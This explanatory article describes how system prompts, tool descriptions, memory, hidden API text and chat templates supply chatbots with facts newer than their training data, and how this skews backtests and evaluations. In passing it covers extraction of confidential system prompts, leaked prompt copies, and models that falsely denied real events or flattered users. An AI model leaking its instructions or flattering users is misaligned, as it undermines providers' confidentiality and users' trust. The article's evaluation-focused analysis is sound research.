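# How system prompts and retrieval reveal facts newer than a chatbot's training data

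## What does it mean for a chatbot to know something newer than its training data?

A large language model is a program that writes text by computing, one word or part of a word at a time, what is likely to come next. What it learns in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that training sets. The training text comes from before some date, so the weights contain no reliable information about later events. Chatbots built on these models still answer many questions about later events correctly, because the surrounding software gives the model other text along with the user's question, such as standing instructions, today's date, notices about recent news, and pages from a web search. Saying that a chatbot "knows" last month's news is therefore ambiguous, because the information may be in the weights or in text supplied with the question, and the answer can look the same either way.

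Most users have no reason to care whether a chatbot learned a fact in training or read it in a system prompt or retrieved document. The difference matters to researchers who want to ask a model to predict events whose outcome is already known, or to find out how it behaves without instructions.

### One question, asked three ways

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with U.S. Department of Commerce export controls. It restored access on July 1. Suppose someone asks Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, whether Anthropic has ever suspended access to those two models. Claude Opus 5's stated cutoff, the date that the developer or the model gives as the end of its training knowledge, is the end of May 2026, before the suspension.

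If a program sends the question through the API, the interface software uses to submit requests to a model, and adds no other text, the model can draw only on its weights. A good answer would then be that it does not know, rather than a confident denial.

If a person types the same question into the chat interface, the public website or app, with web search off, the answer should be correct, including the dates. The app starts every conversation with a system prompt, a block of instructions and facts that the user normally does not see. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-titled page that prints the prompt in English, includes a short notice about the suspension. According to the prompt, Claude knows about these events "only from this notice".

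When search is on, the model can also use retrieval, which fetches documents and adds them to the text it reads. It could then report developments that came after the notice.

These three answers are predictions based on the documentation, not observed test results. Anthropic's *System prompts* covers one version of the prompt, used in some chats with search off. Anthropic does not publish the versions it uses in other chats, including those with search on.

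A case from January 2026 comes closer to an experiment. Hours after U.S. forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked a version of ChatGPT with a cutoff of September 2024 about it, and ChatGPT replied that it had not happened. Two days after the attack, the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) argues that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in so short a time, so the weights were probably the same on both days and the correct answer came from the search. This inference is persuasive, though it rests on very few queries. The case also shows that an app with search available does not always use it. Automated routing determines whether to search for each question, and the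 companies do not disclose how.

### How the model comes to read a fact

Applications assemble what a model reads from several sources. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, list system instructions, conversation history, user messages, retrieved content and the output of tools. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a weather lookup or a search engine. Both the provider that runs the model and the developer who builds on it may write system instructions.

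Anthropic's *Define tools* describes one such assembly. When a developer's request includes tools, Anthropic's API constructs a system prompt that contains, in order, a sentence announcing that tools are available, formatting instructions, the tool definitions, the developer's own system prompt, and the tool configuration. If the model calls a weather tool, the developer's program runs the lookup and sends back the result, which is added to the conversation. The model can then discuss today's temperature in San Francisco, which was not in its training data.

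All the text around the weights has a collective name, scaffolding: the system prompt, tool descriptions, search results, stored memories of earlier chats, uploaded files. The weights do not need to change for the model to use any of it, and a little notation makes clear why. At each step the model computes

p(next word | x; θ)

where θ stands for the weights and x for everything in the text so far. Training sets θ, and θ then stays put while people use the model. But x is new with every request. Part of what training teaches a model is to exploit x. After a passage which states that access returned on July 1, "July 1" becomes a very likely continuation when the user asks for the date, for much the same reason that a person can answer questions about a newspaper article without having known the story beforehand. If the next conversation starts without the passage, the fact is gone, unless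 a memory feature carries it over.

In the formula, the output depends on both θ and x. This makes measurement hard because an evaluator sees the output but often cannot see all of x.

### Three routes to later knowledge

A fact can be newer than a model's stated cutoff and still be in the weights. Developers train models first on a large body of text (pretraining), then on instructions and on people's preferences between answers. All of these materials contain knowledge from their time, as Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMLagBench*, and the later stages may add newer knowledge than the first. Which date a developer publishes as the cutoff is partly a matter of convention. Anthropic has given two dates, one through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and a later one for the training data as a whole. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these were January and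 July 2025. If that model correctly answers a question about April 2025, its training data could explain the answer without a hidden prompt.

The second kind of cutoff, the effective cutoff, is the date after which tests show that the weights hold no reliable knowledge. The term comes from Cheng and colleagues' *Dated Data* (2024), which defines it separately for each resource a model has learned from. *Dated Data* gives the example of a person seeking tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 whose knowledge of the tax code ends in 2022. One model can therefore have several effective cutoffs, and it may have more than one even for general news. Pęzik and colleagues asked models about events from 2021 to 2025 and found that Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped in February 2023 and again, much more sharply, in December 2024. Anthropic's declared cutoff was January 2025.

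Asking a model for its training cutoff may not give the right date. In the same study, xAI's Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, a year earlier than the date xAI declared, and the test results supported xAI's date.

A chatbot can also get a newer fact from its prompt, where the provider, the developer or the user has written it. This text can change within days. On October 30, 2026, Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 listed Claude Fable 5.1 among the newest models, and by November 9 it listed Fable 5.2. Even a date alone is, in a sense, newer knowledge. A model with a May cutoff that reads a November date can infer that its knowledge is about half a year old and hedge accordingly, though it has learned nothing about what happened in between.

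Finally, retrieval brings in text that nobody selected in advance. That text depends on the question, the day, and whether the chatbot searches at all. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Claude generally calls a tool when the request matches what the tool does and the answer is not already in its context, and answers directly when the knowledge is stable. Evaluators sometimes try to keep later information out of retrieval by limiting searches to pages from before a given date, but search engines do not enforce these limits reliably.

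The routes differ in what it takes to shut them off. Knowledge in the weights is present wherever the model runs. A provider's notice in a chat app should be absent when the same model is used through another access path, and retrieved pages should be absent when the tools are off. Neither is certain, because an outsider has to rely largely on the provider's account of the access path.

### Post-cutoff leakage, and the other kind

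Post-cutoff leakage occurs when facts later than a chosen cutoff date enter a model's answers. In the cases considered here, they enter through the model's scaffolding. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) defines these facts as events, data points or entities that did not exist, or were not public knowledge, before the cutoff date. The chosen date need not be the model's own training cutoff. If a researcher wants to know what a system would have predicted in 2023, anything from 2024 counts as leakage, whether or not the model trained on it.

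Post-cutoff leakage is different from what security researchers call "system-prompt leakage." Nayan and colleagues define the latter as the unauthorized reconstruction of protected instructions from a model's output. An attacker gets a company's confidential prompt out of its chatbot, either by asking outright or through a series of innocent-looking questions. Post-cutoff leakage can happen without an attacker or a secret. The provider may have published the prompt in full, and the user may only have asked about the news.

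The two problems overlap in one case. When a provider keeps its system prompt private, an extracted copy may be the only evidence of which later facts the prompt contains. The best-known warning about scaffolding is based on such a copy.

That warning comes from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which discusses backtests. A backtest asks a system to forecast, as of a past date, events whose outcome is already known. Researchers use backtests to avoid waiting months or years for the answers to questions about the real future, but the results are worthless if the system has seen the answers. Researchers therefore tend to pick events from after the model's stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues object that developers publish this date to let users know when answers may be unreliable, not to support this kind of test. The date may cover only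 pretraining, while preference data from a later stage lets in a little information about what came afterwards.

They then add that even where the cutoff is correct for the model itself, "system prompts and other scaffolding" can leak information. Their example is Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, when the model's cutoff without search was November 2024. Its system prompt reportedly stated that Donald Trump was the current president and was inaugurated on January 20, 2025, and contained the phrase "semiconductor export restrictions 2025". The word "reportedly" is theirs and is warranted, because they cite an online collection of leaked prompts, not Anthropic.

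This is modest evidence. The paper has no experiment in which such a snippet improved a forecast, and according to Anthropic's documentation, updates to the chat prompt do not apply to the API, so this text would spoil a backtest run on the website but not one run through the API. The logical point still holds. A model's weights normally contain nothing newer than its release date, since most providers do not change a version's weights after releasing it. Paleka and colleagues make an explicit exception for updates to the system prompt, which a provider can revise long after release. An evaluator who considers only training or release dates will miss those updates.

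### Why providers do it on purpose

Much of this "leakage" is deliberate. Anthropic says the chat prompt is meant partly to give Claude up-to-date information, such as the company's current models and products. Simon Willison, who blogs about software, reads the notice about the export controls as a way to keep Claude from giving incorrect answers about them. The wording supports his reading, since it instructs Claude to confirm the suspension and not deny that it happened.

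The Maduro case shows that a chatbot without current information can dismiss a true report. The search company Perplexity's chatbot suggested to *Wired* that claims of a capture probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. CJR calls the failure to search in such cases a product defect, which seems fair for a company that sells a chatbot. The remedy is to give the model more current text, more often. But this makes it harder to use the chatbot to find out what the weights contain, and an evaluator running a backtest would count the added text as contamination.

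### Two senses of "default behaviour"

The same ambiguity affects tests unrelated to forecasting. Evaluators often want to know a model's default behaviour, which is what it does when they add no instructions of their own. This can mean the behaviour of the model with nothing added by anyone, or of the product as shipped, with the provider's system prompt, tools and settings in place. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes "models", which people access through an API, from "systems", the consumer products that contain them, and finds that their scores often don't match.

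Anthropic (2026) reports some of its own tests in both settings, and in one of them, which model did better by default depended on the setting. The company gave its models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite political sides, and had another Claude model grade the answers. Through the API with no added instructions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view 41.4% of the time, compared with 45.7% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5. On Claude.ai, Sonnet 5.5 did so 60.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% for Sonnet 5.

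Anthropic attributes the gap between the API and Claude.ai to the Claude.ai system prompt, which tells the model to engage even-handedly across viewpoints. That is an effect of instructions, and it doesn't prove that adding facts newer than the training data to a prompt would change behaviour as much. The gap is also not always large. In a test of longer conversations about elections, Claude Haiku 5.5 responded appropriately throughout in 99% of conversations through the API and 98% on Claude.ai.

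Which sense of "default behaviour" applies depends on whether the question is about the tendencies training has left in a model (the first sense) or what the public encounters (the second). If a report doesn't say how the model was accessed, readers have to guess which was tested. Even naming the API may not be enough, because the provider can add hidden instructions to what the developer wrote. In the OpenAI developer forum post *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, dmarkin reports a system prompt that is always on, even for API requests, and that gives the model a cutoff and the current date.

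## What do chat apps tell their models about later events?

Anthropic publishes some of the system prompts for its Claude apps, and they contain several facts later than the models' stated cutoffs. Anthropic included some of these facts on purpose, for example in a paragraph about a news event, while others appear in text written for another purpose, such as a list of products. Chat apps also give a model tool descriptions and memories of earlier chats, but outsiders can see much less of that text.

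### The suspension notice

In its system prompt of November 9, 2026, Anthropic tells Claude Opus 5 that its reliable knowledge cutoff is the end of May 2026. Without search, Claude should neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it can't verify, and should say that it often cannot know whether they are true.

The notice about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is an exception for one piece of news. It lists the models' release on June 9, their suspension on June 12, the Department of Commerce's lifting of its export controls on June 30, and the return of access on July 1. Claude should confirm all this if a user asks. It should discuss the export controls fairly and without personal opinions, as with other current political topics, and point to Anthropic's public statement for further detail. Because the notice may be out of date, Claude should check for newer information when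 it can search, and otherwise send the user to Anthropic's site.

With only the general rule, Claude would have to tell customers it didn't know about its own maker's models, which would be honest but strange. The notice prevents this, but it also spoils some backtests. For example, a model whose knowledge stops in May could fairly be asked "Will export controls force an AI company to suspend a model before the end of 2026?" if the notice didn't contain the answer.

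The notice was probably not added as an emergency fix. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated July 24, more than three weeks after access returned, and Willison (2026) had quoted the notice by August 9. Opus 5's training data ended almost two months before its release, an ordinary gap but long enough for the model to miss important news about Anthropic.

Opus 5 came out after the suspension, so a late stage of its training could have covered it. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) includes the same notice, also on November 9, for an older model with a cutoff of January 2025. Haiku 4.5's API identifier ends in 20251001, apparently the date October 1, 2025. Unless Anthropic has changed the weights since then, the model's training cannot have covered the suspension, which happened in June 2026.

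Claude Opus 4.6's cutoff, the end of May 2025, is later than Haiku 4.5's, but the prompt for that day in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) has no suspension notice. If both models follow their published prompts with search off, Haiku 4.5 should give the dates and Opus 4.6 should reply that it can't know. A tester who inferred cutoffs from these answers would wrongly conclude that Haiku 4.5 has the later one.

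Text in a prompt can also be stale or inaccurate. Anthropic's safeguards redirect some questions from its Fable models to Opus 5, and the Opus 5 prompt includes a passage from the company's blog for Claude to quote if this confuses the user. In the prompt's version of the passage, Claude Opus 5 takes over, but in a copy of the blog post from about the time of the suspension, it is Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic either edited the post later or changed the quotation. The November prompt also still calls the situation "very recent", five months after Fable 5 first appeared. So an evaluator cannot assume that everything in a dated prompt was true on that date. Because of the redirection, the model a tester selects in the app is also not always the one that answers.

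### What a product list and a date give away

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, according to Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026). Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of the model's training data and an earlier date for the end of its reliable knowledge. Yet its app prompt of November 9, 2026 lists Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as the most recent public models. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announces Fable 5.2 that same day. Opus 4.6 could therefore name Fable 5.2 in the app on the day it launched, more than 17 months after Opus 4.6's reliable knowledge ends.

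A model can infer from this list that Opus 4.6 has successors, because the prompt describes it as coming "from an earlier generation", and the version numbers suggest how many. A new tier called Mythos sits above Opus. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safety measures for biology and cybersecurity, so a reader could guess that Anthropic thinks its newest models are dangerous in those fields. According to the prompt, a small number of trusted organizations are using an earlier Mythos model in Project Glasswing.

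How much this harms a backtest depends on the question. The prompt contains the answer to "Will Anthropic introduce a class of model above Opus before the end of 2026?" It offers only a hint about how well the best models will do on some programming test, since the list contains no scores.

The list also contains no release dates, though earlier lists did. Model identifiers in Anthropic's 2025 prompts typically ended with the date, as in "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929". The prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.7 said that the model came out in February 2025, four months after its October 2024 cutoff. Even a prompt that only tells a model what it is can therefore include a fact newer than its training data.

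When Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in its product lists, it also changed the description. The October 30 prompt for Opus 4.6 listed additional safety measures in Fable 5.1 for biology, cybersecurity, and AI research and development. The November 9 version leaves out AI research and development. Someone who asked Opus 4.6 on both days about the safeguards on Anthropic's newest Fable model could get different answers, even though the weights of Opus 4.6 were the same.

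The other routine addition is the current date. Anthropic's published prompts contain a placeholder that the app fills in with the date. The prompt instructs Opus 4.6 to answer as a highly informed person in May 2025 would if talking to someone from the current date. That person would know of many scheduled events, such as the US midterm elections on November 3, 2026. A model that learned this date in training and is told that today is November 9 can infer that the vote has taken place, but not who won. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to account for the gap when users ask about current officeholders, by giving its latest information, warning that it may be outdated and suggesting a web search.

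### An election most of these models had already read about

The system prompts of several Claude models include a short passage saying that Donald Trump defeated Kamala Harris in the 2024 US presidential election and took office on January 20, 2025. Paleka and colleagues used this passage as an example of leakage through a system prompt, but for most of the models known to have received it, the events came before the stated cutoff.

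Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 have a cutoff at the end of January 2025, eleven days after Trump's inauguration. Anthropic's prompts also give a January 2025 cutoff for the earlier Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but their training data included public web text as of March 2025. The cutoff for Opus 4.6 is more than four months after the inauguration. Unless Anthropic filtered the news out, all these models were trained on text about a Trump presidency that began in 2025.

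Willison explains that the prompt repeated the 2024 election result because Opus 4.6 would otherwise deny that Trump was president. The model had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election, and this, combined with its training cutoff, led it to reject the true claim about 2024. Willison reports that the passage disappeared with Opus 4.7, which has a cutoff of January 2026. The prompt for Opus 5 doesn't contain it either.

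He includes no conversation in which Opus 4.6 makes the mistake, but the account is plausible. By early 2025, people had been writing about Trump's false claim for four years and about his second victory for only a few months. Opus 4.6's cutoff is half a year after the election, so the cutoff alone would not explain the mistake. The model's knowledge of the months before it would also have to be weak. Anthropic admitted to such a weakness in one prompt for Claude Haiku 3.5, which gave a cutoff of early December 2024 and told the model to warn users that its information might be limited on events very close to the cutoff, "such as the election of Donald Trump".

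For these models, then, the passage corrects unreliable knowledge instead of adding knowledge of events after their training data ends. Evaluators still need to know the passage is there, because if Opus 4.6 names the right president in the chat app, the answer could come from the prompt and is weak evidence of how well the model learned about early 2025 in training.

The election passage would be news to models with cutoffs in 2024, but there is little published evidence about their prompts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a cutoff at the end of October 2024, days before the vote, but the version of its prompt in Anthropic's documentation in October 2025 has no election passage. Claude was instead supposed to explain that it couldn't know about later events.

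The evidence that Sonnet 3.7 did receive the election result is a leaked file, *Claude_Sonnet_3.7_New.txt*, from the GitHub user elder-plinius. It is supposedly the prompt for a chat with web search on May 16, 2025. It gives the same October cutoff, reports the election and the inauguration, and attributes this information to Anthropic. If the copy is genuine, Anthropic gave Sonnet 3.7 the result in some chats and published only a version of the prompt without it.

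The copy may not be reliable, since one instruction breaks off mid-sentence where another begins. Long stretches match the published prompt almost word for word, which supports its authenticity, although a forger could have copied them. Breunig (2025) quotes the same instruction about when to search, but he may have relied on the same leak. How much the prompt reveals about later events also depends on which training cutoff one accepts. Paleka and colleagues gave November 2024, and only the inauguration clearly falls after that date.

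| Model and prompt | Stated cutoff | Election text | Relation to the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7, published | End of October 2024 | None | – |
| Sonnet 3.7 with search, leaked | End of October 2024 | Result and inauguration | After it |
| Haiku 3.5, text and images | Start of December 2024 | Trump's election, in passing | Just before it |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | End of January 2025 | Result and inauguration | Just before it |
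| Opus 4.6 | End of May 2025 | Result and inauguration | Months before it |
| Opus 4.7, as Willison reports | End of January 2026 | None | – |
| Opus 5 | End of May 2026 | None | – |

The Haiku 3.5 prompt shows that a system prompt can reveal a fact unintentionally. Anthropic mentioned Trump's election there only to illustrate a rule about caution, but the example also gives the model the winner's name. Whether this counts as leakage is unclear, because Anthropic published a second, text-only prompt for Haiku 3.5 with a cutoff of July 2024, which would make the election result a later fact.

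For Claude Sonnet 3.5, Anthropic relied on rules about later news. The model's cutoff was April 2024, before France's snap parliamentary election that summer, and its archived prompts don't give the results. In one prompt, Anthropic tells Claude never to call later events unverified or rumors. In another, it adds that Claude should not speculate about ongoing elections. These rules can prevent false denials without supplying any news, so they harm a backtest less than the election passage does.

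### Tool descriptions

Anthropic's published system prompts leave out the descriptions of the model's tools, which Willison considers arguably more important than the published text for getting the most out of the app. In April 2026 he asked Claude to list its tools and copy their descriptions exactly. Claude named 23, including tools for searching the web, checking the weather, fetching sports data and looking through past conversations. The list is Claude's own account of what it had read, and whether such accounts can be trusted is a question about detection.

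A tool description explains what a tool does and when to use it, often with examples. These examples can include facts newer than the model's training data because people write them after that data ends, with recent news in mind. The best-known case is "semiconductor export restrictions 2025", a phrase that Paleka and colleagues reported from a leaked Claude prompt and that reads like a sample search query. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, also discusses leaked tool prompts that Anthropic had not published.

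The copy of the Sonnet 3.7 prompt from elder-plinius doesn't contain the phrase. However, the copy omits a set of query categories that it refers to, and the phrase could have been there or in another version.

If the phrase is genuine, it would reveal to a model with a cutoff in late 2024 that restrictions on semiconductor exports were a live topic in 2025, but not who imposed them, on whom, or whether they became tighter. The model would have predicted that much anyway, because the United States had been restricting chip exports to China since 2022. The phrase is therefore a much weaker leak than the election passage, which states an outcome, but it is also harder to catch. An evaluator checking a prompt for statements about the news would find the election passage quickly and could easily miss a sample query.

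A later event can also shape a prompt without appearing in it. After the release of Claude 4, Breunig noticed what he calls a hot-fix in its prompt, apparently the instruction against opening an answer with flattery. He guesses that Anthropic added it because OpenAI's GPT-4o had become embarrassingly sycophantic about a month before the release, too late for Anthropic to train against the same fault. If he is right, an event from after the training period changed how Claude behaved, but no model could infer the GPT-4o episode from an instruction not to flatter people.

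The tool descriptions may change during a chat. The Opus 4.6 prompt tells Claude to run a tool search before concluding that it lacks access to something, such as the user's calendar, because the app may not load some tools until Claude searches for them. Even a perfect copy of the text at the start of a conversation could therefore miss descriptions added later.

### Memory and earlier messages

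Claude can use old chats through memories generated from the chat history or by searching past conversations directly. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describes an August 25 update that made memory work across ordinary chats and Cowork, an app for longer office tasks. Memory is on by default for individual users on the Free, Pro and Max plans and off by default for organizations on the Team and Enterprise plans. Users can read and edit what Claude remembers, and memory excludes sensitive topics such as health unless the user opts in.

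Memory can reveal later events to a chatbot even when web search is off. For example, a researcher might talk to Claude in October about a company's bankruptcy, which Claude has looked up online. In November the same researcher opens a new chat, turns search off and asks Claude to forecast the company's future as of the previous spring. If the earlier chat left a memory that Claude now reads, Claude will see the bankruptcy. This problem is plausible but not documented, and it is easy to avoid. A tester can use a new account, or switch off both memory and access to past chats and check that the stored topics are empty.

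Memories, unlike the suspension notice, differ from user to user. Two people who ask the same model the same question on the same day may get different answers because of what each discussed weeks before, and neither could find the cause in Anthropic's published prompts. The same is true of the preferences users can save in their settings.

Newer knowledge can also come from another model in the same chat. According to the Opus 5 prompt, users can switch models mid-conversation, so earlier messages may correctly give a different name or cutoff. If a user asks Opus 5 about events in early 2026 and then switches to Haiku 4.5, the Opus 5 answers stay in the conversation. Haiku 4.5 can then discuss events a year after its own cutoff without a search or a notice from Anthropic. Starting a new chat with the model being tested avoids this.

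### How much of this text can outsiders read?

Anthropic's archive of chat prompts goes back to the Claude 3 models in July 2024, and it is detailed enough that Willison turned it into a version history showing each change. It is the best official source on what a chat app tells its models, but it shows much more reliably that a fact was present than that it was absent.

In April 2026, Anthropic's documentation described a system prompt that its apps use at the start of every conversation, but its introduction didn't mention that there were several versions. Anthropic has since added that it publishes only one of them. A reader of the older page could reasonably have assumed that the Sonnet 3.7 prompt was complete and concluded that the model never received the election result, which is wrong if the leaked copy is genuine.

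Anthropic may also have changed what it publishes. Sonnet 4.5's prompt in the October 2025 archive tells Claude to search for current news without asking permission, and to take particular care with deaths, elections and appointments. Those instructions make little sense in a chat with search off. The published Opus 5 prompt tells Claude to check for newer information "when it can search", so Anthropic probably also uses the suspension notice in some unpublished versions.

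Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. That may be an overstatement, because xAI announced in May 2025 that it would publish the prompts for its chatbot Grok on GitHub. If Willison is right about OpenAI and Google, outsiders looking for later facts in the prompts of ChatGPT and Gemini have to rely on extracted copies or on the chatbots' answers. The forum report of a cutoff and a current date in an OpenAI system prompt concerned API requests, so it doesn't establish what ChatGPT's own prompt contains. Anthropic's prompts list its newest models and explain awkward news, but that isn't evidence that OpenAI's or Google's prompts do the same.

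## Does an API call without a system prompt reach the bare model?

Evaluators usually test models through an API because it seems to give them control over the model's entire input. A chat app adds its maker's system prompt. In an API request, the evaluator can leave the system prompt empty, and it is natural to assume that the model then receives only the question.

That assumption can fail. Software on the provider's side turns the request into one continuous text, with markers that show where each message starts and who wrote it. Chat models need some formatting of this kind. But the provider can also insert sentences of its own, known here as hidden API instructions. In the earlier notation, where x is everything the model reads, a request becomes

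x = (h, s, q)

with h for the provider's hidden text, s for the developer's system prompt and q for the question. Leaving s empty does nothing to h. For several OpenAI models, h has apparently contained a cutoff, a date or instructions about style.

### The sentence added to GPT-4o mini

In 2024 a developer tested OpenAI's API with very short system messages, one of which told the model to repeat the message over and over. GPT-4o mini instead kept repeating "You are trained on data up to October 2023", which the developer had not written. The forum thread about this, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, also reports the model's reply to a system message four tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The model said "Yes, that's correct!" and offered its help, as if the developer had just told it its training cutoff. A fine-tuned version, which a developer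 had trained further for a special purpose, responded in much the same way.

Another developer wondered whether the model had hallucinated the sentence, then reproduced it and flagged it to OpenAI. An OpenAI employee confirmed that the company appends a knowledge cutoff sentence to the system message for GPT-4o mini. That confirmation is much stronger evidence than the model's own output, which is what most reports of hidden instructions rest on. Developers saw similar signs in the larger GPT-4o, but the employee confirmed the practice only for the mini model, and one test in the thread produced a cutoff of January 2022.

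The API's token count evidently left out the sentence OpenAI added. In one test, the developer's program calculated that it was sending 11 tokens, and the API reported 11 tokens of input.

The employee explained that GPT-4o mini can't identify its knowledge cutoff on its own, so without the sentence it would make more mistakes about the previous year's events. OpenAI could have told developers to write such a sentence themselves, but that would have depended on all of them reading the documentation. The employee admitted that failing to document the change was a mistake.

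October 2023 is the model's own cutoff, so the sentence contains no news that could reveal an answer in a backtest. But it could distort a test of honesty. Suppose an evaluator leaves the system prompt empty, asks GPT-4o mini about events in 2024 and counts how often it invents an answer. The score would reflect both the model's weights and the sentence, which OpenAI added to improve that score. If the evaluator ran the same questions on a rival model whose provider adds nothing, the comparison would favor GPT-4o mini for a reason that does not appear in either prompt. OpenAI gave no figures, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

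### GPT-5 and today's date

In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) describes sending GPT-5 the words "current date" through the API on August 15, 2025, with no system prompt. The model returned that day's date. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the same date in French. A model's weights can't contain the date of a future request, so the date must have come from text that OpenAI supplied, and the developer's system prompt did not replace that text.

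The rest of what OpenAI supplied is less certain. Willison reproduces a version of the text that Tommy Hughes extracted from the model. It contains the date, a sentence describing the model as an AI assistant accessed via an API, and a setting called "oververbosity" with a value of 3, on a scale from 1 (the shortest possible answers) to 10 (the most thorough). Willison couldn't confirm this text, but when he asked GPT-5 about the setting, the answer was about 3 out of 10.

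*TO OPENAI*, a forum complaint, contains another version with the same date. This one adds a knowledge cutoff of October 2024 and an instruction to avoid heavy formatting such as Markdown, LaTeX or tables unless someone explicitly asks for it. The sentence about the API is identical in both copies. A model inventing its instructions would be unlikely to produce that sentence twice, though one person could have copied from the other. Only the complaint includes the cutoff, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the date.

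OpenAI's later guide to a newer model, *Using GPT-5.5*, advises developers to leave the current date out of their prompts because the model already has it in UTC, the international time standard. The guide doesn't explain how the model gets the date.

A hidden date changes an evaluator's input every day, even if the model version and the visible prompts stay the same. This hardly matters in an algebra test, but it matters a good deal when the right answer depends on the date. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* opens with a complaint from a developer who was testing a scheduling agent. The agent had to treat one particular day as the present because its prompt included search results from that day. In February 2026 the developer told four models to behave as though it were February 6. GPT-5-mini's answer was February 12, with the explanation that it was following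 the system message over the developer's instruction. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models used February 6.

GPT-5-mini's explanation matches a ranking that OpenAI has published for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models. In the gpt-oss format, what most people call the system prompt goes into a "developer" message. A separate "system" message contains the model's identity, its cutoff, the current date and its reasoning effort, and it takes precedence if the two conflict. OpenAI designed this format to mimic one of its APIs, so its hosted models probably use a similar ranking. If so, an evaluator who fills in the system prompt field, or leaves it blank, would control only the developer message.

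A reply in the same forum thread contains text, reportedly from GPT-5.2, that instructs the model to be concise, warm and honest, to use emojis only when asked, and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI has not confirmed the text. If it is genuine, it matters more than the date for tests of default behaviour, because an evaluator who measured sycophancy with an empty system prompt would have measured a model that had been told not to flatter. According to the text, a developer or user can explicitly override these defaults, but they would stay in force for an evaluator who adds no instructions.

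### A cutoff that was 14 months too early

Hidden text can also be wrong. In 2026, dmarkin found that GPT-5.4 gave its cutoff as June 2024, cited its system prompt as the reason, and would not "state reliably" anything later. OpenAI's documentation gave a cutoff 14 months later, August 31, 2025. Someone in the thread reproduced the problem, thought a platform system prompt might explain it, and promised to raise it with the team.

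A stale line can do this because the model has no separate index of its knowledge. Its answer depends on both the weights and x, which now includes a statement that its knowledge ends in June 2024. Chat models are also trained to be careful about events after their cutoff, so a disclaimer becomes a likely continuation even when the weights would support a correct answer. For example, the US presidential election of November 2024 falls inside the 14-month gap. The training data of a model trained on text up to August 2025 covers the result extensively, but with the stale line in x, the model might still reply that it cannot know who won.

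A stale cutoff date in a prompt makes a model's knowledge look older than it is. This is the reverse of post-cutoff leakage, in which a news notice in the prompt makes the knowledge look newer. An evaluator who used GPT-5.4's refusals to estimate where its knowledge ends could be off by more than a year. There is a little evidence that the model had learned the newer facts, since another user in the thread got news up to June 2025 from it without a web search.

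GPT-5.5 showed the same symptom, mostly in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. *Stealth Model Swap?*, another forum thread, gives GPT-5.5's documented cutoff as December 1, 2025, but the model's answer was June 2024, 17 months earlier. When a user forbade web search and asked for the latest OpenAI model it knew of, the answer was GPT-4o, from May 2024. Another user asked for the latest news on the war in Ukraine, with dates, and got an account that stopped in late June 2024.

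The user who started the thread suspected OpenAI of sending requests to an older model. An OpenAI representative said the company was investigating three possible causes: an outdated answer about the cutoff, the routing of requests between models, and an inconsistency in the documentation or the interface. The answer about Ukraine is consistent with either of the first two. A model told that its knowledge ends in June 2024 may leave out later events to match that date, while an older model would leave them out because they weren't in its training data.

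OpenAI gives June 2024 as the real cutoff of gpt-oss, and the date appears in the sample system message it publishes for those models. Someone may have copied that line into the hidden text for newer models. Or the newer models may have seen the line so often in training examples that they learned to repeat it. In that case the error would be in the weights, and deleting the hidden text would not fix it. Neither thread establishes which explanation is correct.

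### Chat templates can add a date too

A researcher can avoid any hidden text a provider might add by downloading an open-weight model and running it themselves. But the model comes with a chat template, a small program that turns a list of messages into the text the model reads, and some templates insert dates.

Meta's *Llama 3.1*, the official description of the prompt format for Llama 3.1 and 3.2, shows a system message that begins with two lines, "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" and "Today Date: 23 July 2024". The Llama 3.1 template did not insert these lines by default at first. Meta later updated it to do so, and yuchenlin noticed the change in *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*. Two researchers who downloaded the model a week apart could therefore have run the same weights with different text before every question. The updated template adds the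 lines even when the user supplies no system message.

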